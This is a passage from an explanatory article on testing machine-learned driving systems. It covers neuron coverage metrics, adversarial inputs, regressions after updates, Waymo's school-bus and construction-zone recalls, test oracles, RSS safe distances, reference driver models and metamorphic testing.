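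The team's program, DeepXplore, takes an ordinary image and several networks trained for the same task, then changes the image step by step to make one network disagree with the others and to activate more neurons. It can use calculus to find which way to change the pixels because a network's output varies smoothly enough. The team kept the images realistic by allowing only certain changes, such as different lighting or dark patches resembling dirt on the lens. Starting from 2,000 images, DeepXplore found between 1,720 and 1,930 disagreements for each driving network. One network correctly steered left in the original image but steered right, into a guardrail, in a slightly darker version.

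These results show that the search works, but they give less support to the coverage measure. In one experiment on digits, DeepXplore found 871 disagreements when it ignored neuron coverage and 776 when it tried to increase coverage, which rose only from 69.4% to 70.6%. Pei and colleagues thought this was worthwhile because the images became more varied. *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) argued that the faults found in such tests probably came from the search for adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to fool a network, and that high coverage contributed little.

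Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, tested whether images that produce higher neuron coverage also fool a network more often. They took two standard methods for making adversarial examples and added a term that rewards more even activity across neurons, which raises coverage. With eight networks and four coverage thresholds, they produced 2,095 test suites and more than 200,000 images. Coverage had a strong positive correlation with the share of images that fooled the network in only 2 of the 64 results, and a negative correlation in 33. Higher coverage also tended to make the images less natural.

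An experiment with handwritten digits shows one way this happens. Harel-Canada and colleagues began with 30 images of each digit, all of which the network classified correctly, and altered them to increase neuron coverage. Coverage rose by about 40%, but the network classified 45% of the altered images as an 8. Images of an 8 activate more neurons than images of most other digits, so making other digits look like an 8 was an easy way to raise coverage. They also point out that a single image with a car and a stop sign could cover a neuron for each without testing how the network handles either one alone.

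The score also depends heavily on the threshold. In a six-neuron example from the same paper, one input scores 67% with a threshold of 0 and 17% with a threshold of 0.75. This may help explain why 25 random inputs covered nearly all neurons in experiments that *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (2019) cites. That paper also reports further errors found after coverage had reached 100%.

In *Correlations between Deep Neural Network Model Coverage Criteria and Model Quality* (2020), Yan, Tao and colleagues retrained networks on tests generated by a coverage-driven tool. According to the summary in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022), the quality of the networks did not rise with coverage.

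Researchers have since proposed many refinements. A prominent one from 2023, called neural coverage, drops the threshold and measures how widely the neurons' outputs vary and how they vary together. *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* (Kim, Humbatova and colleagues, 2026) argues that it doesn't qualify as a coverage measure, because adding tests can lower the score. If two tests give a neuron the outputs +10 and −10, the variance is 100. Two more tests, with outputs of +5 and −5, reduce it to 62.5. The 2023 method avoids this by ignoring any test that would lower the score, but the result then depends on the order of the tests. When Kim and colleagues shuffled the same tests 20 times, the lowest score was up to 10.42% below the highest. The measure also has no maximum, so testers can't use it to decide when to stop.

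Kim and colleagues also argue that a good coverage measure need not rise with the number of faults found, because a test suite made only of unusual cases may find many faults and still leave most ordinary behaviour untested. Most studies, including that of Harel-Canada and colleagues, count only adversarial examples as faults, although networks make plenty of mistakes on ordinary images. The negative results therefore don't prove that neuron coverage is useless. But its supporters have not shown that a high score makes a network safer to use, and without that evidence it can't do for a network what MC/DC does for flight software. Research on ordinary programs has also found only a weak link between code coverage and the ability to find faults, but aviation engineers combine code coverage with requirements and readable code.

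### Could engineers build a driving model like a chip?

The review suggests bringing the chip method to vehicles by defining clear interfaces between functions such as sensing, perception and localization. In a car built this way, perception might produce a list of nearby objects with their positions and speeds, and a planner would use only that list to choose a path. Engineers could then test the planner separately from perception by giving it a perfect list and checking the path it chooses.

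An end-to-end driving model has no such dividing line, because developers train it as a whole to turn camera images directly into steering commands or a planned path. Salay and colleagues advised against using machine learning end to end because ISO 26262 depends on dividing a system into components with defined roles.

Neural networks are more repetitive than most software, but this doesn't answer Parnas's objection. Every neuron of a given type performs the same kind of calculation, and engineers can verify the chip that performs it. They can also prove that an adder works by going from one identical part to the next, because its behaviour depends on how those parts fit together. But a network's behaviour depends mainly on its parameters, which vary throughout the network, so proving that one neuron calculates correctly doesn't show that the whole network recognises pedestrians.

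Chips also remove small electrical errors at each stage, because a logic gate that receives a slightly low voltage for a 1 sends out a clean 1. A car would not correct errors this way even if it had clear interfaces. If perception leaves a pedestrian off the list it sends to the planner, the planner can't put the pedestrian back. Engineers can still test the parts separately, but they can't conclude that the car is safe just because the planner is correct.

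Developers could train an end-to-end model to output a readable list of objects along with its path. Engineers could then check the list, but the model might not use it when choosing the path. If developers forced the path to depend only on the list, the model would lose everything the list leaves out, such as which way a pedestrian is looking. Chip designers accepted comparable losses because the restrictions let them build much larger systems. Nobody has yet demonstrated a similar gain for driving, and the review presents the idea as a direction for research.

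Constrained-random testing is the easiest part of the chip method to apply to driving, because testers can generate traffic situations without understanding the network's parameters. But chip engineers can check each result against a golden model, and no one has such a reference for good driving.

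## Why can a few tests of a learned function not stand for the cases between them?

Even with a perfect reference for good driving, engineers could run only a limited number of tests, so they would need a reason to believe that the cases between those tests would turn out much the same. For a physical function, the reason is often that the outcome can change only a limited amount between similar cases.

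Suppose the outcome f changes by at most L for each unit of change in the input. Mathematicians call L a Lipschitz constant, after Rudolf Lipschitz. For any two inputs x and y,

|f(x) − f(y)| ≤ L · |x − y|

If engineers space their tests h apart, every untested input in the range lies within h/2 of a tested one, so its outcome differs from the nearest test result by at most L·h/2.

The stopping distance of the example car from the section on brakes changes fastest at the car's top speed of 100 km/h, by about 1.05 metres for each km/h. If engineers measure a stop at every multiple of 10 km/h, any other speed is within 5 km/h of a measured one, so the stopping distance at that speed is within about 5.2 metres of a measurement.

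This bound also works when the worst case lies in the middle of the range. The lightly damped bracket that shook most at 3,000 revolutions per minute has a peak about 120 revolutions per minute wide. The damping sets that width, so an engineer who knows the damping can tell that the speed sweep needs steps much narrower than the peak.

### Where the bound stops helping

A braking decision is either yes or no, and no finite L covers a jump between the two. Engineers can instead apply the bound to the confidence score behind the decision, which usually changes continuously with the image. Suppose SMIRK's network gave a figure a score of 0.60 in two similar test images. The cut-off is 0.448, so the bound guarantees a detection in every image between those two only if L·h/2 is less than 0.152.

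Engineers can find a value of L that is certain to be large enough by working out how much each layer of a network could magnify a difference in its input, then multiplying the results. In a hypothetical network of 20 layers that could each triple a difference, the product is about 3.5 billion. The true value is probably far lower, but the engineers don't know it. With an L of 3.5 billion, the guarantee would not rule out a change in the score from 0 to 1 between two almost identical images.

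Spacing the tests more closely doesn't solve the problem. Ten levels for each of 20 parameters make 10²⁰ combinations, and a simulator that ran a billion of them every second would need more than 3,000 years. Even then, a case in the middle of a grid cell would differ from the nearest test by half a step in all 20 parameters, which puts it about 4.5 times as far away as in a grid with one parameter. Twenty parameters is also few for a street scene, which a camera records as hundreds of thousands of pixels or more.

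A network's answers still aren't arbitrary. SMIRK's detector, for example, recognised children without having trained on any. Engineers can also use a random sample of tests to estimate how often a network fails in similar conditions, whatever the value of L. But that estimate is an average, so it doesn't identify which neighbours of a successful test will fail.

### How a steep function can look smooth

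A simplified detector shows why a network can seem stable in many tests and still fail on an input close to the tested ones. Suppose it multiplies each of 100,000 pixel values, on a scale from 0 to 1, by a weight of either +0.01 or −0.01, adds the results, and reports a pedestrian if the total is above zero. For one image, the total is 2.

Nobody would notice if every pixel changed by one brightness level out of 255. If the changes are random, their effects nearly cancel out, and the total typically moves by about 0.01. An engineer could test a thousand random changes, and the function would detect the pedestrian every time. But if every pixel changes in the direction that lowers the total, the total falls by 3.9 and the function no longer detects the pedestrian.

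Real networks are more complicated, but small effects can add up in them too, and programs that search for adversarial examples exploit this. Ordinary changes on the road, such as a shadow or a slight turn of the camera, aren't designed to fool a car, but they also alter many pixels together in a pattern, so random noise is a poor guide to their effect. In the DeepXplore tests, for example, a darkened image misled a driving network.

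Aharon Azulay and Yair Weiss showed in the late 2010s that well-known image classifiers could classify a picture differently when it moved by a few pixels. They traced part of the problem to a step in which networks shrink an image by discarding values at regular intervals. For example, keeping only the first and third values of the row 0, 0, 1, 0 gives 0, 1. If the row shifts one place to the right, becoming 0, 0, 0, 1, the same step gives 0, 0 and the feature is lost. Blurring the values before discarding some of them reduces the effect.

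Training on shifted copies of the images also helps, but Azulay and Weiss found that the networks then tolerated shifts mainly in pictures that resembled the training set. They tested older networks that classify single photographs. A car receives many frames a second and may recover from a miss in one of them, so an error in their tests doesn't necessarily mean that a car would miss a pedestrian.

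### What reflective clothing did to pedestrian braking

Tests on complete cars show the same kind of irregularity on a much larger scale. In *A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance*, Kidd and Spivey (2025) tested three 2023 models for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers. Each car drove at 40 km/h in the dark towards an adult dummy on a crosswalk. The dummy wore black clothes, white clothes, a reflective running jacket over black, or black with reflective strips at the joints, which help human drivers recognise a moving person. The researchers ran the tests with no street lighting, with 10 lux, and with the 20 lux that US guidelines recommend for crosswalks.

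The cars hit the dummy in 59% of 167 runs. The Honda CR-V hit it in 84% of its 55 runs and the Mazda CX-5 in 88% of its 59, but the Subaru Forester hit it in one of 53. The Honda never slowed down in runs with the jacket or the strips, although it did slow for the same dummy in plain black or white under street lighting.

The Mazda's results are the most instructive for anyone hoping to interpolate. This table gives its average reduction in speed before impact, with headlights on low beam:

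| Clothing | No street lighting | 10 lux | 20 lux |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 30% | 31% | 84% |
| Reflective jacket over black | 53% | 58% | 62% |
| Reflective strips on black | 0% | 0% | 0% |

With black clothing, raising the light from 0 to 10 lux made almost no difference, but raising it from 10 to 20 lux made a large one. The jacket helped on the unlit road but made the result worse at 20 lux, so an engineer who tested it at one light level could have drawn the wrong conclusion about another. Each figure comes from at most six runs, and Kidd and Spivey did no statistical tests, so the smaller differences may be due to chance. The result for the strips is less likely to be, because neither the Honda nor the Mazda braked for them under any lighting.

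The CR-V's success in IIHS's standard night test did not carry over to the reflective jacket. The standard test used dummies in black shirts and blue trousers, and the CR-V had earned a rating of "advanced" in it, according to Carrier Management (2025), an insurance trade publication. An engineer would naturally test a pedestrian in dark clothes as the worst case, assuming that greater visibility never makes detection worse.

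Kidd and Spivey could not tell whether the sensors or the detection software were to blame. They suggest that the strips may have broken up the body's outline, and that a standard dummy may encourage manufacturers to design too narrowly for it. The Subaru performed well across all these conditions with equipment already on sale. The researchers chose difficult conditions, so the collision shares are a poor guide to ordinary driving. IIHS's *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025) cites earlier IIHS research that found pedestrian braking systems reduce pedestrian crashes by 27% overall. Kidd and Spivey note that this benefit did not appear on unlit roads at night.

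### Why a repair does not stay local

A manufacturer could try to fix such a fault by training its detector on more images of people in reflective clothing. A toy detector with two weights shows how this can go wrong. It multiplies an object's "uprightness" by 0.6 and its "shininess" by −0.3, adds the results, and reports a pedestrian if the score is above 0.5. A person in a reflective jacket has a value of 1 for both features and scores 0.3, so the detector misses them. A traffic cone with an uprightness of 0.9 and a shininess of 1 scores 0.24, so the detector correctly ignores it.

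Training on the jacket images raises the second weight from −0.3 to 0. The person now scores 0.6, and the detector finds them. But the cone now scores 0.54, and the car brakes for it. The old weight made the detector miss the person in the jacket, but it also kept the detector from mistaking the cone for a person. In a network with millions of weights, each weight contributes to the answers for many different images, so nobody can easily list which other answers depend on the weights that training changes.

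In 2021 Sijie Yan and colleagues at Amazon studied these losses in image classifiers. They used the term "negative flip" for a case that the old model gets right and its replacement gets wrong. Overall accuracy can hide such cases. Suppose an old model fails 300 of 10,000 tests and its replacement fails 200. Failures have fallen by a third, but the replacement may pass 220 tests that the old model failed and fail 120 that it passed. A driver who relied on the car to handle one of those 120 situations is worse off.

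Yan's team reduced negative flips by giving extra weight during training to the cases the old model had answered correctly. Developers can also freeze most of a network's parameters, or rerun every old test after each update. Rerunning the tests catches regressions in the stored cases but not between them, so each new version weakens the evidence engineers gathered on the previous one.

### Waymo and the school buses

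A change in one part of a driving system can also spoil behaviour that depends on another part. Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, discovered this with school buses. US drivers generally have to stop for a school bus while its red lights flash and its stop arm is out.

Waymo described the fault in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which it filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator. Its cars already had a feature to stop them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the system predicted other road users' intentions. After that, the software sometimes classified a Waymo car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus, and the car drove on while the bus's lights were still flashing. Waymo did not disclose whether the prediction method or the priority feature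 was learned, so the regression followed an update but was not necessarily caused by retraining.

Waymo identified the first such event on 22 September and later linked 12 traffic citations to the fault. It installed a fix on all affected cars between 5 and 17 November, and in December it filed a recall covering 3,067 vehicles.

Violations continued. Austin's school district had reported 19 by the time of the recall. Five came after Waymo wrote to the district on 5 November to reassure it about the company's updates, according to Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems*. Some of the cars in those five cases may not yet have received the fix. CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses* reported at least four violations in Austin between the update and late January 2026. Blad (2026), in *Schools Flag Safety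 Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities*, reported that Atlanta's schools had counted nine since May 2025. Some of those nine may have had a different cause, because the count began three months before the faulty release.

The National Transportation Safety Board's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives preliminary findings on a later incident, in Austin on 12 January 2026. A Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus. It then sent a remote assistant in Michigan a question about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five human drivers also passed the bus.

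That violation does not prove that the November fix had failed, since the car stopped and a person gave the wrong answer. But the software had requested help with a bus that was displaying strobing red lights and two stop arms in clear daylight. *Why are Waymo vehicles failing to stop for school buses?* (Lung and Carlson, 2026) reported that Waymo had met the Austin district in December to review data on different light patterns and conditions. Different flashing patterns mean much the same to a human driver, but engineers can't assume that a detector will respond to them in the same way.

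On 9 November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the recall had worked. Most of the violations happened after Waymo had said the fix was complete, according to the Reuters report *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (Claims Journal, 2026). Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March (*US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, The Straits Times). Both statements can be true if the later violations happened mainly in the winter, or if some of them never led to a citation.

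Nobody outside Waymo can work out how often its cars fail at school buses. The company says that its cars meet thousands of school buses every week, that none of these incidents involved a collision, and that the cars perform better than human drivers, who used to commit more than 10,000 such violations a year in Austin. It has not published the number of encounters for each software version, which would show how much the fix helped. Even a serious fault can be rare enough to escape a few tests. If a car failed in one encounter out of 1,000, a team that staged 100 would have about a 90% chance of seeing no failure.

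### Construction zones and emergency scenes

Waymo's construction-zone failures recurred in different forms. Waymo reported in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) that its cars drove past ramp-closure signs into planned freeway works six times on two days in Phoenix in April 2026. The company restricted freeway driving until it had improved how the cars responded to closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closed lane and entered lanes with active construction.

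Waymo restricted freeway driving again and decided to recall 3,871 vehicles. It began installing new software on 16 June, resumed freeway trips on 25 June and finished the update on 29 June. The software was meant to recognise construction zones better, give them priority over other hazards and slow the car when it might be in one.

In November, three Waymo cars entered a construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, and another tried to pass police vehicles holding back traffic on Interstate 280. California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November. The department noted that these incidents had followed the corrective actions taken after May, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. Waymo then stopped freeway operations nationwide and filed a new recall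 over closed lanes on 19 November, while still working on the remedy, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*.

Waymo filed another recall the same day, after a collision at an intersection where an officer was directing traffic. The car had followed the officer's directions, but then something briefly blocked its view of the officer. A test with the officer in full view would not have revealed this problem.

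The published evidence can't establish that the sequence of incidents from Phoenix to Burlingame was one fault that Waymo repeatedly failed to fix. In the June recall, Waymo left the field for the cause blank. It wrote that the cars had given too much priority to avoiding other hazards "and/or" had failed to recognise the construction zone. The software may have failed to identify the cones or signs correctly, or it may have identified them and still chosen the closed lane. These failures call for different repairs, and outsiders can't tell which one occurred in which car. The production dates in the recall go back to March 2022, so the problem probably did not arrive with a single release, unlike the school-bus fault, which did.

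Other companies may have similar trouble. In a letter to developers of driverless systems on 8 July 2026, NHTSA (2026) described a "clear pattern" of vehicles interfering with police, firefighters and ambulances. Some had driven into active emergency scenes, and some had failed to respond to flashing lights, flares, smoke, fire or traffic cones. The agency asked developers to prioritize the problem and arranged to hear their solutions by the end of the month. It didn't name companies or say how many incidents there were, so the letter can't show how common the failures are or whose systems are worst.

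NHTSA rejected the view that emergency scenes are rare "edge cases" and called the failures a functional insufficiency, the kind of problem that ISO 21448 addresses. A few tests can't easily cover emergency scenes because the same elements can appear in so many arrangements. The five cues in NHTSA's list, each present or absent, already give 32 combinations, and changes in the weather or the position of a fire engine add more.

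### What a mechanical repair looks like

General Motors' 2014 ignition-switch recall is a useful comparison. The switch in several models turned too easily, so a heavy key ring or a jolt could knock the key out of position while the car was moving, shutting off the engine and disabling the airbags. A compensation fund later accepted claims for 124 deaths.

Once engineers understood the defect, they could describe it with one number, the torque needed to turn the key. A stiffer switch required more torque, which anyone with a torque gauge could check. The physics is monotone, because a switch that holds against the heaviest key ring and the hardest jolt also holds against lighter key rings and milder jolts. Replacing the switch could not change how the car steered or braked in normal driving.

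Mechanical defects are not always easier to find. General Motors took about a decade to order the recall, partly because it had changed the switch in new cars without changing the part number, which confused its investigators. Dealers then had to replace the part by hand in some 2.6 million cars. Waymo found its school-bus fault within weeks and updated its whole fleet less than two months after the first known event. But while an outsider can check a replacement switch by measuring its torque, Waymo has published no comparable measurement that would let an outsider confirm that its repair will work the next time a car meets a school bus.

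## How can anyone say what the right decision was?

Engineers can use a torque gauge to tell whether a replacement ignition switch is good enough, because they know what reading to look for. But people testing a driving decision often don't know what the right decision was. Software testers call a source of right answers an oracle, and they call the difficulty of finding one the oracle problem.

The computer scientist Elaine Weyuker described this problem in a 1982 paper on what she called non-testable programs. Some programs compute answers that nobody knows yet, so a tester has nothing to compare the output with. Others compute answers that a person could work out, but only with an impractical amount of effort. Weyuker also noted that a tester can often tell that an answer is wrong without knowing the right one, for example when a payroll program pays a clerk four million pounds for one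 month's work.

In 2015 Earl Barr and colleagues surveyed research on test oracles, the means of judging whether a program's output is correct, and grouped them by source. Some oracles come from a written specification. Testers derive others from indirect evidence, such as an earlier version of the program or a known relation between its outputs. Testers can recognize some faults, such as crashes, without a specification. When none of these methods works, a person has to look at the output and decide whether it is correct.

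Learned functions have the oracle problem more often than most software because developers turn to training when they can't specify the function they want. If someone could write down exactly which pictures show a pedestrian, a programmer could turn that description into code, and nobody would need to train a network. When developers don't have that description, testers don't have it either. *Perspectives on Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* likewise observes that some of the most compelling uses of AI are in areas where nobody can write an adequate specification.

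For perception, people can at least supply the right answers by labelling images one at a time. Planning is harder because a situation often has several right answers. A good driver who comes up behind a cyclist might slow down or move over. A test against a golden model that produced only one of these responses would fail a car that took the other.

Tesla uses its customers as a kind of golden model. According to the review, it treats situations its cars encounter on the road as test cases and the driver's correction as the right answer. This gives Tesla realistic tests on a scale no team of labellers could match. But a driver may take over out of impatience, or fail to take over because they didn't notice a mistake.

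### Forbidden states and the safe distance

An anti-model avoids the need for a single right answer by listing what a car must never do. Collision is the obvious first entry, but a car boxed in by traffic can't stop every other driver from hitting it. *Pass-Fail Criteria for Scenario-Based Testing of Automated Driving Systems* (2020) therefore makes the verdict depend on how other road users behave. If they all behave reasonably, any collision is a failure. Otherwise, the car receives a score based on the collision's severity. The car also loses marks for leaving too little room, though always fewer than for a collision.

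Somebody still has to define "reasonably". Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), of the driver-assistance company Mobileye, tried to do so in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*. They start from the legal duty to take reasonable care and turn it into five rules, which they call Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). A car must not hit another from behind, cut in recklessly or insist on its right of way. It must take care where visibility is limited, and it must avoid a crash if it can do so without causing another.

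The first rule becomes a formula for the smallest safe gap between two cars travelling in the same direction:

d = v_r·ρ + ½·a·ρ² + (v_r + a·ρ)²/(2·b_r) − v_f²/(2·b_f)

The speeds of the rear and front cars are v_r and v_f, and ρ is the rear car's response time. The first term is the distance the rear car covers during that time at its original speed. The second is the extra distance it covers if it accelerates at a, the maximum assumed, while responding. The third is its braking distance from the higher speed reached by then, if it brakes at b_r, the least braking it must apply. The last term subtracts the distance the front car travels while braking at b_f, the hardest braking assumed for it. If the result is negative, the safe gap is zero.

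Suppose both cars are travelling at 30 metres per second, or 108 km/h. The rear car responds in 0.5 seconds, may accelerate at 2 m/s² in that time, and expects the front car to brake at no more than 8 m/s². If the rear car promises to brake at 4 m/s², the terms are 15 + 0.25 + 120.1 − 56.25, and the safe gap is about 79 metres. If it promises 6 m/s², the third term falls to 80.1 and the gap to about 39 metres. The table adds two other assumptions about the front car:

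| Rear car brakes at | Front car brakes at 8 m/s² | Front car brakes at 10 m/s² | Front car stops instantly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 m/s² | 79 m | 90 m | 135 m |
| 6 m/s² | 39 m | 50 m | 95 m |

A car that follows two seconds behind another at this speed leaves a gap of 60 metres. The same gap breaks the rule in the first row of the table but, unless the front car can stop instantly, obeys it in the second. If the rear car could be relied on to brake at 8 m/s², as hard as the front car, 19 metres would be enough. Most of the 79 metres therefore comes from assuming that the front car will brake twice as hard as the rear car.

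Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge this. A more pessimistic assumption about the front car covers more of what might happen, but it makes the rear car drive more cautiously. At the extreme, the rear car would have to treat every moving car ahead as stationary. They argue that regulators should choose the assumed values.

Once somebody has chosen the values in the formula, the rule can be used to prove that the rear car won't hit the front car. A collision can't happen unless the gap first becomes too small. At that moment the rear car still has just enough room to respond and brake as the formula assumes. If it does, it won't hit the front car before the gap is safe again or the rear car has stopped. The same argument applies each time the gap becomes too small. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) reports a proof of this result for motion along a lane, produced with theorem-proving software.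 The proof doesn't apply if the front car brakes harder than b_f.

Regulators have also set following distances directly. UN Regulation 157, which covers systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways without the driver's attention, requires a gap of 26.7 metres at 60 km/h. *A Diversity Analysis of Safety Metrics Comparing Vehicle Performance* (2023) uses the regulation's distances as a simple check, marking any smaller gap as unsafe. At 60 km/h, the RSS formula with the values above gives 30 metres if the rear car brakes at 4 m/s² and 17 metres if it brakes at 6 m/s², so a car that keeps exactly the regulation's distance would fail RSS with the 4 m/s² value but easily pass with 6 m/s².

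### A standard with the numbers left blank

In April 2022, IEEE, an international engineering association, published IEEE 2846, a standard on what an automated car must assume about other road users. It lists which quantities need a limit in common situations, such as following a car or passing a pedestrian near a crossing. When one car follows another, for example, the designers of the following car must assume some maximum braking by the vehicle in front. Slides from IEEE (2022), prepared shortly before publication, give these limits as symbols without values and state that the standard sets no pass or fail criteria for any scenario.

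The slides show why the working group might have hesitated to fill in the numbers. IEEE defines behaviour as reasonably foreseeable if it is technically possible and has a "credible or measurable rate of occurrence". The group reviewed 30 technical documents and found top pedestrian speeds of 1.8 metres per second for walking in a laboratory, 4.6 for one set of people crossing at intersections, and 12.4 for running, which is about as fast as an Olympic sprinter at full speed. Someone standing five metres from a car's path would reach it in 2.8 seconds at the lowest of these speeds and 0.4 seconds at the highest. A car designed for the highest speed would have to drive very slowly past everyone on the pavement.

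The slides cite a German rule that lets designers assume vehicles in front will brake at no more than 10 m/s². In the table above, assuming 10 m/s² instead of 8 m/s² adds 11 metres to the required gap.

A later document, IEEE 3321-2024, describes ways to choose and check the values. According to IEEE's *WG*, the working group's web page, IEEE 2846 does not cover errors in perception and prediction, and it does not guarantee that the whole system is safe. If a car's camera misses a pedestrian, the car can apply every assumption correctly to the road users it has detected and still hit the pedestrian.

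### A careful driver as the yardstick

Under Regulation 157, an automated system must not cause collisions that are reasonably foreseeable and preventable. *Scenario-based assessment of automated driving systems* (2024) explains that the regulation uses the simulated performance of "a skilled and attentive human driver" in three types of scenario to determine which collisions were preventable. *State of the Art Study of the Safety Argumentation Frameworks* (2023) credits the driver model to Japan's delegation.

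The model driver is mainly a set of delays. The driver notices a car cutting in from the next lane once that car has moved 0.375 metres from the centre of its lane. Judging the risk takes 0.4 seconds, and another 0.75 seconds pass before the brakes begin to act. Braking then builds up over 0.6 seconds to 0.774 g, about 7.6 m/s².

Suppose the automated car is travelling at 60 km/h and a car doing 40 km/h cuts in. The gap closes by 6.4 metres before the model driver brakes, by 2.9 metres while the braking builds up, and by 0.7 metres before the speeds match, so the driver needs about 10 metres. If the gap was 12 metres when the other car's movement became noticeable, a collision was preventable, and the automated car fails if it collides. If the gap was 8 metres, a collision doesn't count against the automated car.

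The threshold depends on whose reactions the model copies. A driver who took a quarter of a second longer to react would need 11.4 metres, so a collision from a gap of 11 metres would be a failure by the first driver's standard but excusable by the second's. Another model, the Fuzzy Safety Model, assumes a driver who anticipates trouble and slows gently and early, which would avoid some collisions that waiting and then braking hard would not.

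*The Application of Driver Models in the Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) distinguishes two qualities a reference driver should have. A careful driver recognises risk in time, and a competent one can control the car in a critical moment. It isn't obvious how much of each quality to require. Drivers vary in skill, and a weak one makes a poor reference, but too much caution would stop the car from making progress.

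Waymo uses a stricter reference, a model of a driver who is "non-impaired, with eyes always on the conflict" (NIEON), which no real person always is. The model's response time varies because people react sooner to an obvious threat than to one that develops gradually. In 2022 Waymo reported simulations of fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, in which either the NIEON model or Waymo's software replaced one of the human drivers. The model avoided 62.5% of the crashes and reduced the risk of serious injury by 84%, while the software avoided 75% and reduced the risk by 93%. The crashes were few, and Waymo had written both the model and the software, so the result is better evidence that such a comparison is possible than that the car is safer by a particular margin.

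A driver model can misrepresent how people drive. *A human factors approach to validating driver models for interaction-aware automated vehicles* (2021) tested a model that some automated cars could use to predict what other drivers will do. The study fitted the model to each of 3,279 real lane changes on a busy motorway and then ran it in the same conditions. The model crashed or left the road in 41.7% of the cases, although the human drivers had completed the manoeuvres. Fitting a model to human data therefore doesn't guarantee that it will drive like a human. The study didn't test the model in Regulation 157, so its results can't be used to judge that model's accuracy.

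The scenarios may also make the reference driver perform better or worse than it would on the road. For example, a driver who cuts in may brake halfway through, while a simplified version of the scene might keep that car's speed constant. The reference driver could then avoid a collision in the simplified scene that it couldn't have avoided on the road, and the automated car would have to meet a standard that no careful driver could. *Scenario-based assessment of automated driving systems* examines this by running the regulation's driver models in recorded traffic and in simplified versions of the same events.

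*A Quantitative Method to Determine What Collisions Are Reasonably Foreseeable and Preventable* (2023) replaces the single verdict with an estimate of the probability that a skilled and attentive driver would fail. It leaves the choice of driver model to future work.

### Checking answers against each other

Testers can sometimes find a mistake by comparing two outputs, even when they don't know what either output should be. Tsong Yueh Chen and colleagues introduced this method, called metamorphic testing, in 1998. For example, a tester who doesn't know the sine of 40 degrees still knows that the sine of 140 degrees must be the same. If a program gives different values for the two, at least one is wrong.

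Zhi Quan Zhou and Liqun Sun applied the idea to Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving software, in a study published in 2019. Apollo's laser scanner measures more than 100,000 points in each sweep, and the software groups them into obstacles. Zhou and Sun added random points outside the area that the software searches for obstacles, which should never make an obstacle on the road disappear. For each number of added points, they ran 1,000 pairs of sweeps, with and without the extra points, and counted the pairs in which the software found fewer obstacles with them. This comparison didn't require anyone to label the obstacles. The software found fewer obstacles in 2.7% of the pairs with 10 added points, 12.1% with 100, and 33.5% with 1,000.

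The IIHS night tests can serve as a metamorphic test of whole cars. Reflective strips that make a person easier for human drivers to see should not make a car less likely to brake. Under the brightest street lighting, the Mazda braked hard for a dummy in black but did not brake at all when the dummy also wore the strips. A tester can call that a fault without deciding how much the car should have braked.

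*Perspectives on Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* suggests basing such relations on the physical world. Real objects don't vanish or move impossibly fast, and a car remains a car whichever way it faces. These relations work well for perception because the right answer should stay the same while the image changes.

They are harder to find for driving decisions. If a tester mirrors an image of an empty road that bends left, the car should steer right by the same amount. But in a mirrored image of a busy street, everyone is driving on the wrong side, so the car shouldn't simply mirror its original response. Darkening an image a little shouldn't change the car's speed, but darkening it a lot should, and somebody has to choose how dark the image must be before the speed should change.

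A function can also be consistently wrong. For example, a detector that never reports a pedestrian would satisfy every relation that requires its answer to stay the same. Metamorphic testing can find faults with little effort, but passing the tests doesn't show that the answers are right.

### What a reasonable driver would have done

Courts have no complete specification of good driving, but for more than a century they have judged drivers by whether they took reasonable care. Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, and William Widen, a law professor at the University of Miami, want to apply that test to automated cars. As the review describes their proposal, an "AI driver" would have to do everything a competent human driver does, including obeying traffic law, following social norms and handling rare situations at least as well as a competent person. Koopman and Widen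 have argued that the manufacturer should be liable if an AI driver takes less care than the law expects of a person.

Applying the ordinary rules of negligence to the car has a practical advantage for someone it has injured. To prove that a product was defective, the victim may need experts to examine the software and show that a better design was possible. Under negligence rules, the victim would only need to show that a careful driver would not have done what the car did. A car that ran over a clearly visible pedestrian would have driven negligently even if its manufacturer could prove that it had fewer crashes than human drivers.

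Legal judgment can take in details that a formula leaves out, such as an officer's gestures or children playing near the road. But it normally comes after somebody has been hurt, and engineers need an answer before they release the software. According to the review, the law also has no precise definition of a reasonable driver, even for people. The idea developed over decades of cases, and a comparable understanding of a reasonable AI driver might take many years. It also isn't obvious that the machine should have the same duties as a human driver. A car with laser sensors may detect a pedestrian in the dark whom no human driver could have seen, and a court would have to decide whether hitting that person was reasonable.

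### Bad decisions that end well

Suppose a car drives at 50 km/h past a parked van that hides the pavement, and nobody steps out. With a response time of half a second and braking of 8 m/s², the car needs 19 metres to stop. If a child had appeared 15 metres ahead, the car would have hit them. At 30 km/h, it would have stopped in less than 9 metres. A tester who looked only for collisions would pass the car at either speed.

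The opposite also happens. SMIRK hit a pedestrian who was running towards it, even though it had braked as early as its rules allowed.

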